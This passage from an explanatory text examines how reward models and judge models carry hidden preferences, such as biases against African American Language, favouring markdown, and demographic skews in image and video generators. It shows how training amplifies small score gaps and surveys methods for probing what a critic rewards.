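People who ask for advice or a story rarely specify which variety of English the answer should use. A critic's scores can influence this representational choice, which has no real counterpart in pictures.

Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 reward models on African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation that many Black people in the United States and Canada speak. They compared it with White Mainstream English, their term for what others call standard American English. They took 1,843 requests from the original RewardBench, each with a preferred and a rejected answer, and used software to rewrite them in African American Language. The software applied ten rules of grammar and ten of pronunciation, such as leaving out "is" in "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

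On the rewritten texts, the critics were on average 4 percentage points less likely to score the preferred answer higher. All 17 did worse, 12 of them by a statistically significant amount, and the largest drop was 7 points. In the iPhone PIN example, one critic correctly favoured a refusal when the request was in White Mainstream English, but favoured giving out the PIN when it was in African American Language. How often such mistakes happen can't be judged from this one example.

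All 17 critics also scored the White Mainstream English version of an answer higher than the version rewritten in African American Language, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. Even when the user had written in African American Language, the gap was 0.34 to 0.85 standard deviations. A language model trained on these scores would learn to answer in White Mainstream English, however the user wrote.

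The result was different for texts written by people. Mire and colleagues scored 2,365 social media posts and other texts in African American Language, along with translations by people into White Mainstream English. Six critics scored the translations higher, nine scored the originals higher, and two showed no significant difference. Mire and colleagues think this may be partly because the texts had no requests attached and were unlike the answers critics usually score. Awkward rewriting may also have lowered the scores of the rewritten answers. Speakers of the dialect had given the pronunciation software 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness, and one rewritten answer contains "uploat" for "upload", which a critic that penalises misspellings would mark down in any dialect.

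The drop in accuracy is harder to explain this way, because the same software rewrote both answers in each pair. However, the accuracy measurement depends on people still preferring the same answer after the rewriting. Mire and colleagues suggest that a shortage of African American Language in preference data partly caused the drop.

If Razin and colleagues are right, implicit critics should find text rewritten in another dialect especially hard to score, because the wording changes but the meaning stays the same. The three critics in the study with "DPO" in their names lost 1, 2 and 5 points, which shows no sign of this. But there are only three of them, and the critics differ in many other ways.

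It isn't obvious that a chatbot should copy a user's dialect. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American Language found a chatbot less trustworthy and less suited to its role when it used their dialect than when it used standard English. They think speakers of a dialect should help decide whether chatbots use it. Training a chatbot with one of these critics will probably make it use standard English without anyone having consulted those speakers.

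### Judging stories

Developers often use a judge model to grade literary writing. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), a survey, reports that these grades agree closely with people's for ranking whole story-writing systems, but only moderately to weakly for individual stories. Averaging over many stories probably cancels out many of the judge's errors. A service that uses a judge to pick the best of several drafts doesn't get that benefit, because it relies on the grades for individual stories.

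Training a critic on readers' choices may help. For *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) collected 43,827 comparisons between Reddit stories for training and 2,480 for testing. They report that their reward models agreed consistently with people about new stories written by AI. The survey describes a less encouraging experiment, in which a model trained on people's ratings of stories did no better than one that was only instructed to rate them.

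Judge models seem to favour AI writing. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), people and a judge model rated stories by humans and by AI on 11 aspects of creativity. People rated the AI stories significantly higher on authenticity and elaboration, but found no significant difference on the other nine aspects. The judge strongly favoured the AI stories, and on some aspects it gave all of them the same mark, even though they came from different language models. The paper calls this self-preference, but the judge may favour AI prose in general, since it scored several models' stories alike. The human and AI stories could also have differed in many ways, so the comparison can't show which feature of the writing raised the judge's scores.

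*Judging the Judges* (2026) tests the effect of formatting by presenting the same content with and without markdown, the code for headings, bold text and bullet points. Four of five judge models chose the formatted version more often than people did, by 17 to 40 percentage points. The comparison with people is weak because it covers only 30 pairs and one person's answers looked no different from random clicking. Even so, the judges' choices were nearly unanimous on texts with the same content, which is good evidence that appearance alone can affect their grades.

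None of this shows that judges reward ornate or incoherent prose. Researchers could test this by adding ornament to a plain story or shuffling its sentences, without changing the events, and comparing the effect on the judge's grade with the effect on readers.

Preferences between human and AI writing can depend on which readers are asked. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), experts preferred human writing to AI writing 82.7% of the time when the AI worked only from a prompt. Lay readers chose the human version 44% of the time, which the paper treats as no clear preference. They tended to praise writing that flowed well or was easy to follow. One lay reader, comparing imitations of David Foster Wallace, a novelist famous for long sentences, asked why the sentences in one passage were "so unbearably long".

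*The Reader is the Metric* (2025) reports that in earlier studies, lay readers often preferred AI writing, while experts preferred human writing. A critic trained on the votes of ordinary readers could therefore learn to give lower scores to long sentences, including those that experts admire.

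## How a hidden preference spreads through the outputs

A critic that gives slightly lower scores to long sentences, or to pictures of male nurses, affects the outputs only when a developer uses its scores, and the size of the effect depends on how the developer uses them. A gap in scores that barely changes which pictures pass a filter can lead a generator trained on those scores to draw almost all nurses as women.

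### Filtering by a cut-off

Suppose half the pictures of nurses in a collection show women and half show men. The critic's scores vary widely within each group, since some pictures are sharper or better lit, and the scores in both groups follow a bell curve of the same width. The average score for pictures of women is higher by only 0.2 standard deviations. In a random pair with one picture from each group, the picture of the woman would score higher about 56% of the time.

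A cut-off that keeps the best 25% of the pictures of men keeps about 32% of the pictures of women, so women make up 56% of the filtered collection. A much stricter cut-off, which keeps one in 1,900 pictures of men, keeps about one in 950 pictures of women, so women make up two-thirds. Both cut-offs are realistic, since they roughly match LAION's cut-offs of 5 and 6.5.

### Picking the best of several

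With the same scores, the highest-scoring of four random candidates is a woman about 55% of the time, and the highest-scoring of 100 is a woman about 62% of the time. Women would be selected much more often if the candidates differed only in gender, but sharpness and lighting usually determine which candidate scores highest.

Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so a picture that wins by a small margin is as certain to appear as one that wins by a large margin. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) shows formally that the method reweights outputs by rank rather than by raw score.

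The method is also limited because, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out, it can only return something that the generator drew. With four candidates, no picture can become more than four times as likely. If the critic wildly overrates an image that the generator draws once in a million tries, a user who gets the best of four will almost certainly never see it.

### Training with a penalty

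Developers who train a generator on a critic's scores usually add a penalty for moving away from the original generator. Training then tries to maximise

average score − β × KL(p, p0)

Here p0 is the original generator and p is the trained one. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of ln(p/p0) over the trained generator's outputs. It is zero if the two generators behave identically and grows as their behavior becomes more different. The number β sets the strength of the penalty.

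One generator does better on this objective than any other:

p*(y) ∝ p0(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

The new probability of an output y is its old probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score r(y), then rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to 1. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) gives a short proof. The objective equals a constant minus β times the divergence between p and p*, and since a divergence is never negative, the objective is highest when p is p*. (That paper uses β for the inverse, so a large β there means a weak penalty.)

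The rescaling cancels out for two depictions of the same subject, so the odds of getting the higher-scoring one rather than the other are multiplied by exp(gap/β), where gap is the difference between their scores. If the gap is 0.2 and β is 0.1, the factor is e², or about 7.4. If β is 0.05, it is e⁴, or about 55.

| Share of the higher-scoring depiction before training | After training, β = 0.1 | After training, β = 0.05 |
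|---|---|---|
| 20% | 65% | 93% |
| 50% | 88% | 98% |

Training should stop at 88% because the total, which is the average score minus the penalty, is highest there. If the favoured depiction scores 0.2 and the other scores zero, an even split has an average of 0.100 and no penalty. At 88%, the average is 0.176 and the penalty is 0.033, so the total is 0.143. Drawing only the favoured depiction raises the average to 0.200 and the penalty to 0.069, which lowers the total to 0.131.

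A very mild preference can produce such a gap. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, a lead of 0.2 for the female nurse means that people choose her 55% of the time. A generator that used to draw men and women equally may then end up drawing women 88% of the time. With β = 1 it would match the choices, at 55%, but a developer who wants visibly better pictures may well choose a much weaker penalty.

If sharpness and lighting vary in the same way among pictures of men and pictures of women, they multiply both totals by the same factor, so the odds still change 7.4-fold. In best-of-n, this variation weakens the effect.

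Even a strong penalty doesn't make the output fair, because it keeps the generator close to its earlier behavior. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) gives the example of a language model that chooses one of two answers 99% of the time. If people are evenly split, the critic scores both answers equally, and the formula leaves the odds at 99 to 1. The paper calls the extreme case, where the model discards the minority's answer altogether, "preference collapse", and reports it in experiments with two small language models.

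All of this describes the optimum, but real training may stop well before it or never find it. A value of β can also only be interpreted relative to the scale of the critic's scores, because multiplying every score by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten.

Some training methods also rescale the scores. *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (2026) describes a popular one, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the generator makes a group of outputs for one prompt. GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four pictures of a nurse are equally good, but the two showing women score 0.72 and the two showing men score 0.70. After rescaling, the pictures of women get about +0.87 and the pictures of men about −0.87. Scores of 0.90 and 0.50 would give the same result. When nothing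 else separates the candidates, a trivial gap can change the generator as much as a large one.

### From a few favourites to one picture

In a toy example from *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025), a generator has three possible outputs, with probabilities of 75%, 20% and 5% and scores of 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. Best-of-four sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of four samples, would return the third output about 19% of the time. At β = 0.1, the training formula raises that output's probability from 5% to 99%.

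As β approaches zero, the generator produces the highest-scoring output almost exclusively. Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024), in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, prove that an image generator trained only to maximise its average score should, in the ideal case, produce a single image for each prompt. An average can't exceed the highest score, so the generator does best by producing the highest-scoring image every time. This is true of any critic, even one that predicts people's taste perfectly, because a better critic would only change which image that is.

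*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same argument about reinforcement learning in general and says the penalty only opposes this pressure. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026) adds that when the penalty is weak, even the ideal result is concentrated on a few outputs. More careful training wouldn't help in that case, because it would only bring the model closer to that result.

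Jena and colleagues also trained two versions of Stable Diffusion on PickScore and on HPSv2. For the prompt "An astronaut riding a rainbow unicorn, cinematic, dramatic", the larger version, trained on PickScore without a penalty, produced six high-scoring pictures with almost the same pose and background. A penalty helped, but finding the right strength was slow because each setting took four hours on eight high-end graphics processors. The larger version produced good pictures at a setting of 10, while the smaller one broke down there and did best at 0.1.

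In the researchers' remedy, the original generator handles the early steps, which settle what kind of picture it will be, and the trained one gradually takes over to fill in the detail. In a study with 36 people and more than 1,500 votes, participants found the results more varied and of higher quality than those of the trained generator alone. That was a weak baseline, since its training had no penalty. The researchers also measured variety against the original generator. If the original drew nearly every boss as a man, a remedy that perfectly restored its variety would still draw nearly every boss as a man.

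Later research has found the same narrowing with newer methods. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), a survey, says that critics tend to give higher scores to certain styles, compositions and colour schemes, and that repeated training draws the outputs towards them. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the example of a prompt for minimalism that produced an oily, over-rendered picture.

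One remedy in the survey sorts each batch into clusters of similar pictures and gives each picture a bonus of λ divided by the size of its cluster. If seven of eight nurses are women and λ is 0.4, the one man gets a bonus of 0.40 and each woman gets 0.06, which more than cancels a score gap of 0.2. But this works only if the clusters separate men from women. If the pictures are clustered by background colour instead, the generator learns to vary the background. Another method, DisCo, compares the faces within a picture and penalises those that look too alike, so a group of White men with different faces would presumably pass.

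### Changing the starting noise

Abdel Magid and colleagues tested what happens to the people in a picture when a program adjusts the starting noise to raise the score, as Mannering and colleagues did with unattractive faces. The program made 100 adjustments for each picture, on three generators that turn noise into a picture in a single pass.

To study race, they used prompts for 15 jobs, such as "photo of a doctor working in a hospital", that didn't specify race or sex. Generators rarely draw a Black female doctor for such a prompt, so to begin with a varied set of people, they searched for starting noise that produced one, using a version of CLIP to compare each attempt with reference pictures and descriptions. Then they raised the critic's score and compared the person's apparent race before and after.

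With HPS, an average of 89.2% of the people who did not look White at the start looked White at the end, compared with 76.1% for ImageReward and 36.2% for CLIP. People who looked White at the start nearly always still did at the end. More than 39% of the people who looked like women at the start looked like men at the end with ImageReward, as did more than 26% with CLIP.

These effects are very large, but the way the researchers labelled race leaves some doubt about their size. They took portraits from the Chicago Face Database, whose sitters had stated their own race and gender, and averaged the CLIP embeddings of each group. Each generated picture got the label of the nearest average. CLIP therefore helped choose the starting pictures and also labelled the results, and HPS is a version of CLIP with further training. Raising an HPS score could move a picture's CLIP embedding towards the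 "White" average without changing the person as much as the label suggests. This can't explain everything, because ImageReward was built on a different network, BLIP, and still produced 76.1%. Having people label a sample of the pictures would show how much of the change is visible.

The starting pictures might also have been fragile. If it took a long search to find noise that produced a Black female doctor, almost any disturbance might bring back the generator's usual doctor, and the change would be wrongly attributed to the critic. Abdel Magid and colleagues included a control that could have tested this, a simple formula based on fine detail that used no training data, but they give no race figures for it in the text. When they lowered the critics' scores, however, the people mostly kept their apparent race, and with HPS and ImageReward, some who hadn't looked Black at the start did at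 the end. If any disturbance were enough, lowering the scores should have produced White doctors as well. This is the best evidence that the critics caused much of the change.

The three percentages don't show how the critics rank by bias, though. The critics use different scales, and the researchers kept the noise method's default weights, which were 5 for HPS, 1 for ImageReward and 0.01 for CLIP. Some critics may simply have had more influence on the images than others.

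The prompts used to test for sexualisation specified sex and sometimes race, as in "full body photo of a Black male riding a bike". A separate classifier judged whether each picture was sexual to any degree. Raising the PickScore increased the share of sexual pictures by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. Bare skin, as a share of the visible person, increased 2.3 times as much for women as for men. The skin measurement is a useful check because a classifier might be more likely to label a picture sexual when it shows a woman. Prompts about eating a pizza or holding a book did not call for fewer clothes.

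### Scores that follow the job market

Abdel Magid and colleagues also scored existing sets of pictures that differed mainly in the person's race or gender, and used regression to estimate how much each attribute changed the score. In one set of artificial faces, 27.4 of the 30 prompts with the largest gender gaps named an occupation, on average.

The gaps correlated with American employment statistics. The critics tended to score male faces higher for jobs held mostly by men, and female faces higher for jobs held mostly by women. But they also scored male faces higher for a good number of jobs held mostly by women, and the reverse didn't happen for jobs held mostly by men.

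The researchers acknowledge that earrings, facial hair and parts of the background sometimes changed along with race and gender in the pictures. A critic that gives beards lower scores would therefore look biased against men. Such differences seem unlikely to produce gaps that follow employment figures across many jobs, since the same beards appear whichever job the prompt names. They are a more serious problem for the overall rankings by race, in which HPS and ImageReward put White people first and Asian people last. White people came first even for unflattering prompts such as "dishonest", and an unnoticed difference between the pictures could partly explain that overall preference.

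Training on scores that follow the job market can make pictures less realistic, even if the scores themselves could be defended as realistic. Suppose 60% of the people in some job are women, and a generator draws women in 60% of its pictures of that job. If the critic scores those pictures 0.2 higher than pictures of men, training at β = 0.1 raises the women's share to 92%.

The audit didn't train any generators, so it is only indirect evidence about training. *Neutral Reward Filtering for Fair Offline-to-Online Diffusion Alignment* reports that critics built on CLIP encode people's apparent demographics, and that training on these critics' scores can narrow the range of people who appear in the outputs. Its remedy is to remove this information from the embedding before scoring, much as Fein and colleagues removed length. In *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues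 (2026) add fairness constraints when training reward models for text, and prove that fairness in the reward carries over to the language model trained on it.

### Who appears in videos

*From Preferences to Prejudice* (Cai, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) traces a preference from people's choices to the finished work. It starts with comparisons between a picture of a man and a picture of a woman doing the same thing. People chose the man more often for 18 of 26 activities in the data behind HPS v2, while in PickScore's data they chose the woman more often for 11 of 18 activities.

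On pictures of people doing 42 activities, such as baking or fishing, the critic HPSv2.0 scored men 0.60 standard deviations higher than women. Two other critics, PickScore and HPSv2.1, scored women higher, by 0.12 and 0.10 standard deviations. Cai and colleagues then trained the same video generator on each critic's scores and used three vision-language models to label the people in its videos.

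| Generator | Men, in prompts that gave only ethnicity | White people, in prompts that said only "a person" | Ethnic groups that appeared, out of seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 89% | 4 |
| Trained on HPSv2.0 | 96% | 87% | 2 |
| Trained on HPSv2.1 | 61% | 93% | 2 |
| Trained on PickScore | 69% | 88% | 5 |

The paper defines its ethnicity scores as each group's share minus one-seventh, an even share among seven groups, but some of its published scores are lower than that definition allows. If the even share is instead calculated among only the groups that appeared, every score corresponds to a whole number of videos out of 420, so the table uses that reading for its figures for White people. On this reading, the share of White people rose with HPSv2.1 and Black people no longer appeared, although Cai and colleagues write that it improved the balance for both groups. Black people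 had appeared in only five of the original 420 videos, so a few wrong labels could affect this result. The automatic labels also agreed less closely with people's labels for ethnicity than for gender.

Training shifted the gender balance of each generator's output toward its critic's preference. A critic's slight bias toward women made the output more balanced, because the generator had been drawing men 90% of the time. A critic with no gender preference would have left that imbalance unchanged.

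The strength of a critic's preference poorly predicted how much the outputs changed. HPSv2.0 had by far the strongest preference, but it only raised the odds of a man from about 9:1 to 22:1. HPSv2.1, with a preference one-sixth as strong, cut them to 1.6:1. The researchers had measured the critics on still pictures from another generator and put all the scores on a common scale, so the score gaps that affected training may have been quite different.

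Combining critics makes their effect even harder to predict. T2V-Turbo, an existing video generator trained with HPSv2.1 and two models that match videos to text, drew men 92% of the time, up from 88% for the generator it was based on. HPSv2.1 used alone lowered the share of men.

The clearest evidence that a critic's preferences cause bias in the outputs comes from an experiment in which Cai and colleagues changed those preferences. They made 2.94 million pairs of pictures with the same activity and ethnicity but different genders. They trained one critic on labels that always favoured the man and another on labels that always favoured the woman. The video generator produced men 98% of the time after training with the first critic and 65% after training with the second.

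The two studies reached different results on race. Abdel Magid and colleagues found that HPS ranked White people highest. On the pictures Cai and colleagues used, HPSv2.0 gave White people the lowest average score of the seven groups, and HPSv2.1 scored Latino people highest, though all the gaps were small. The result may depend on which pictures the researchers use, as with CLIP's biases.

### Goblins

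After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for both words to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), this didn't seem alarming at the time.

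Mentions of the creatures rose again with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI looked at where they appeared. The "Nerdy" personality, an option ChatGPT users could choose, accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". The word was therefore about 80 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in others.

The instructions for the Nerdy personality asked for playful language, which explained some of this. To find the rest of the explanation, OpenAI used Codex, its coding assistant, to compare answers from the model's training that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the answers with those words, which nobody had intended. OpenAI doesn't say how large the gap in scores was or what kind of critic produced it, but the training formula suggests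 that a small gap could have been enough.

The habit spread beyond the answers OpenAI had rewarded. During training, mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without the Nerdy instructions as in answers with them. OpenAI thinks reused outputs helped spread the habit. Developers often use a model's answers as examples for further training, so rewarded answers that mentioned goblins could teach the next model to mention them too. A search of the examples used for GPT-5.5 found many mentions of goblins and gremlins and suspiciously many of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

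In *From Lists to Emojis* (2024), a language model that already used a lot of bold text and lists used even more after training with a biased critic. Training with an ordinary critic, one without the extra biased data, also increased its use of both.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so it kept using them although it never had a Nerdy setting. OpenAI also instructed Codex not to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant (quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*).

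This is a company's account of its own product, and outsiders can't check the figures. Still, the steps fit together well. The word was concentrated in one setting, the reward for that setting was higher for outputs that used it, and the examples for the next model contained it.

Goblins were easy to notice partly because they had been rare. Suppose a word appears in one answer in 10,000, and training multiplies its odds by 7.4. The word becomes more than seven times as common, and regular users start posting screenshots. If a generator already draws nurses as women 80% of the time, and training multiplies those odds by the same 7.4, the share of women rises by only about a fifth, to 97%. The change is much easier to see in the share of men, which falls from 20% to 3%.

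A goblin in an answer about tax looks strange even once, but nobody who asks for one picture of a nurse and gets a woman has reason to complain. OpenAI could delete training examples with goblins in them and lose almost nothing, while no one would want to delete every picture of a female nurse. OpenAI compared answers with and without a word, and the same method would work just as well on pictures with and without a man. But someone would first have to think to check, and the researcher who put "goblin" on the list did so because they had already seen a few in answers.

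## Finding a critic's preferences from its scores

OpenAI traced its models' use of the word "goblin" by comparing the scores of answers that contained the word with the scores of answers that didn't. Anyone who can send a critic a text or a picture and read the score can run a test like this without access to the critic's weights or training data, but they have to decide what to send.

### Scoring every word

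One option is to have the critic score every possible answer of a given length. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025), the study that first compared "Love" with "Freedom", did this with ten reward models, using every one-token answer to the question about the greatest thing ever. Critics built on Gemma scored about 256,000 tokens and those built on Llama 3 about 128,000, including pieces of words, emoji, fragments of code and several kinds of blank space.

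The sorted lists contain things that researchers might not have thought to test. One small Gemma-based critic gave a very high score to "sonder", a word the writer John Koenig coined in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own. Its lowest scores went mostly to slurs and words such as "Hitler" and "murderers". A Llama-based critic from the same developer gave most of its lowest scores to fragments of code.

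To compare the critics with people, the researchers used EloEverything, a website where visitors choose which of two Wikipedia subjects they rank higher. Its 12,515 users had made about 1.8 million choices. The critics scored the same subjects as answers to "What one single thing, person, or concept is the greatest ever?" Five put "Unconditional love" first, but one chose "Sports bra" and another chose *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, a book about minds and mathematics. On average, two critics agreed on the order of about 78% of pairs of subjects (converted from a rank correlation of 0.55), while a critic and the website's users agreed on about 65% (converted from 0.29). The users were volunteers who also saw pictures of the subjects, so some disagreement with the critics is expected.

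The critics made finer distinctions among good answers than among bad ones. Most tokens got low scores, and a few scored far above the rest. In eight of the ten critics, the score also rose more steeply from mildly to strongly positive words than from strongly to mildly negative ones. When the question was about the worst thing ever, the critics were on average more sensitive to differences among negative words, though only five of the ten showed this.

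Christian and colleagues compare this with a finding that people pay more attention to attractions when choosing a holiday and to drawbacks when cancelling one. Developers usually ask annotators which answer is better rather than which is worse. The researchers suggest that this could leave critics poor at telling a bad answer from a terrible one, but they didn't test this by training a critic on the opposite question.

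Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones. After the researchers accounted for how positive each word was, this tendency remained statistically significant in two critics for "best", five for "greatest" and eight for "worst".

### Low scores for groups of people

The Llama-based critic gave "homosexuals" the second-lowest score in the vocabulary, above only a piece of code. EloEverything's users ranked "Black people" about 203rd out of about 7,500 subjects, while the critics' average rank for that subject was 6,591st.

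Christian and colleagues suspect that training against harmful answers caused this. If the names of such groups appear mostly in answers that annotators rejected, a critic can learn to give the names low scores. The lowest-scoring short answers support this explanation, because "Jews" was among them for questions about both the greatest thing ever and the worst. A critic that had learned to treat the group as bad should have given the word a high score as an answer to the second question. This critic seems to penalise any mention of the group, which could teach a language model to avoid the subject.

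The raw lists are weaker evidence than the comparison with people. The Gemma-based critic gave both "blacks" and "pathologist" a score of −9.25, and the training data is unlikely to have contained prejudice against pathologists. Both words are odd answers to the question, which may explain their scores.

### What one word leaves out

Scoring every possible answer becomes impractical when answers are even slightly longer, because a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 16 billion two-token answers. For longer answers, the researchers therefore used a search program that repeatedly swaps tokens to raise or lower the score. The program uses the score's gradient, so it also needs access to the critic's weights.

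The results suggest caution about the one-word rankings. In the Gemma-based critic, "LOVE" scored about 4.6 and "miracle" about 3.9, with around twenty other tokens between them. "LOVE" with asterisks around it, the code for bold text, scored about 9.0. Adding the asterisks thus changed the score several times as much as replacing "LOVE" with "miracle" did. Many of the highest-scoring longer answers were ungrammatical, including one that ended "Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!"

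One-word answers are still useful for comparing critics, because every critic scores the same words. They don't reliably predict how a critic would score two sensible paragraphs, because the critic was trained on whole answers, almost none of them a single word like "sonder". The method also doesn't work for pictures, which have no vocabulary to test word by word.

### Pairs that differ in one attribute

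A tester who already has an attribute in mind can use counterfactual pairs. The estimate is the average change in score:

effect = average of [ r(changed version) − r(original) ]

Here r is the critic's score. Removing strokes from the drawing of an apple was a test of this kind, and so was scoring edited faces. The estimate's accuracy depends on the pairs, because it includes the effect of anything else that changed.

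Suppose a critic adds 0.4 points for each unit of brightness and subtracts 0.1 for darker skin. A tester uses an editing program to darken the sitter's skin in two portraits, A and B. The tester doesn't notice that the program also dims the whole of each picture by one unit.

| Portrait | Skin | Brightness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Lighter | 3 | 6.2 |
| A, edited | Darker | 2 | 5.7 |
| B | Lighter | 2 | 5.8 |
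| B, edited | Darker | 1 | 5.3 |

Both edits lower the score by 0.5, so the tester concludes that darker skin lowers it by that much. Darker skin actually lowers it by 0.1, and the dimmer light lowers it by the other 0.4. Changing the light along with the skin can also hide a bias. If the program had brightened each picture by a quarter of a unit, the two effects would have cancelled out and the critic would have looked fair.

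Regression can separate the two effects if the tester measures brightness. It fits

score = a + b · (darker skin) + c · (brightness)

and finds b = −0.1 and c = 0.4. One can see why by comparing the edited version of A with the original B. They are equally bright, and their scores differ by only 0.1. This works because brightness also varies among portraits with the same skin tone. The two score changes on their own couldn't separate skin from brightness, any more than the training pairs in the street example could separate sharpness from European streets.

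Regression corrects only for measured variables, so unmeasured details such as stray earrings and beards were a problem in the audit by Abdel Magid and colleagues.

Sometimes it isn't clear what to hold constant. Darker skin reflects less light, so a portrait of a dark-skinned person will usually have darker pixels than a portrait of a light-skinned person under the same lamp. If a critic gives lower scores to dark pixels, the dark-skinned person is at a real disadvantage, but a regression that controls for pixel brightness would remove that disadvantage from the estimate. The tester should control for the lighting but not for the skin's effect on the pixels, and a single measure of brightness combines the two.

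An average can also hide effects that go in opposite directions. A critic might score men 0.3 higher than women as engineers and 0.3 lower as nurses. If it were tested on equal numbers of engineers and nurses, it would appear to have no gender preference.

### Rewriting an answer fifteen ways

In *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024) test many attributes of a text at once. They take two answers to the same request, note which one the critic scores higher, and look for changes that would reverse the order.

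The method uses 15 attributes, including clarity, correctness, harmlessness, neutrality and verbosity. For each attribute, GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, first picks out the relevant words in the two answers. It then rewrites the higher-scoring answer to be worse on that attribute and the lower-scoring one to be better, keeping its changes close to those words. This gives 15 new versions of each answer. The critic scores each new version against the original of the other answer.

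In the paper's example, a critic scores two answers to a student who asks for advice about exams. Rewriting the higher-scoring answer to be vague lowers its score, but it still beats the other answer. Rewriting it to encourage cheating makes it score below the other answer. The researchers call a rewrite that changes the critic's choice a counterfactual, and one that doesn't a semifactual. Together, the two rewrites suggest that harmlessness mattered more to this choice than helpfulness did.

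On two datasets with short answers, the method found reversals in both directions for 69% and 80% of the comparisons. On a third, with much longer answers, it found them for only 33%. Random rewrites and an older text-editing program never exceeded 26%, mostly because they rarely improved the losing answer enough for it to win.

Jiang and colleagues then counted how often changing each attribute reversed the order. They compared three critics, including two versions of the same DeBERTa model that differed only in their training data. The newer version had learned from a dataset about harmless answers, and on comparisons from that dataset it was the most sensitive of the three to harmlessness and to closely related attributes such as sensitivity. This is a useful check on the method because the researchers knew from the training data what result to expect.

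Both DeBERTa critics scored a refusal to give out private information about a phone number above an answer that tried to identify the number's owner. The older critic reversed this ranking when the refusal became less appropriate, assertive, relevant, informative or sensitive. The newer one reversed it only when the refusal became less informative or sensitive. The researchers conclude that the newer critic had better grounds for the same ranking. That is plausible, but it rests on one example, which they selected because it matched each critic's overall pattern.

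When a user asked about betting on dog fights, the newer critic correctly favoured an answer that avoided helping. But it scored that answer higher when GPT-4o rewrote it to be disrespectful to the user, and also when GPT-4o added false information. Two much larger critics also gave higher scores to some disrespectful rewrites.

Whether a change reverses the order of two answers depends on how close their original scores were as well as on how much the change moves the score. If making an answer vaguer lowers its score by 0.6 points, the order reverses if that answer led by 0.5 but not if it led by 2. A critic that tends to give close scores can therefore look sensitive to everything. As the researchers acknowledge, semifactuals include both rewrites that moved the score part of the way towards a reversal and rewrites that moved it in the wrong direction, as disrespect did. Reporting the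 change in score as well as the reversals would distinguish these cases.

### Proposing a reason and testing it

A list of 15 attributes can leave out the one that affected a critic's choice. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a small language model to suggest specific reasons for the choice without using a fixed list.

The small model first learns to imitate GPT-4o's explanations of 4,825 comparisons. It then suggests several reasons for each of 4,000 more comparisons. To test each reason, another language model adds the property it describes to the lower-scoring answer and removes that property from the higher-scoring one. The reason passes if the lower-scoring answer's score rises and the other's falls. Further training makes the small model more likely to suggest reasons like those that passed.

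One of the paper's examples is the equation 2v − 24 + 26 = 0. One answer showed step-by-step working and concluded that v is 24. The other gave only the value 4, with 95% confidence. Both are wrong, since v is −1, but the critic scored the first 4.8 and the second 2.4. RewardExplainer's hypothesis was that the critic had rewarded the step-by-step working. Adding steps to the short answer raised its score by 1.3, and removing them from the long one lowered its score by 3.6.

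He and colleagues tested the method on 300 new comparisons for each of three critics, with three reasons for each comparison. The table gives the share of reasons that passed both rewriting tests, using the smallest of their three explainer models.

| Critic | Attributes from the list of 15 | Reasons from GPT-4o | Reasons from RewardExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | 21% | 36% | 48% |
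| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 23% | 35% | 41% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 19% | 38% | 43% |

RewardExplainer did best, but most of its reasons still failed. If rewriting moved scores up or down at random, about a quarter of the reasons would pass both tests. The comparison with the list is also unfair to Jiang and colleagues, because GPT-4o chose three attributes for each comparison by looking at the answers, apparently without the rewriting and scoring that their method uses to find the attributes that matter.

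In a second test, a judge model received the two answers and one reason, and had to pick the answer that should score higher if that reason were the only criterion. With RewardExplainer's reasons, it picked the answer the critic had favoured 86% to 92% of the time, compared with 72% to 79% for the other two methods. For FsfairX, the figure was 92%, although only 48% of the reasons passed the rewriting tests. So at least 43% of the reasons led the judge to the critic's preferred answer but failed to move the score as predicted in both directions. These reasons correctly described a difference between the answers and would probably convince someone who only read them, but there is no good evidence that this difference caused the gap in scores.

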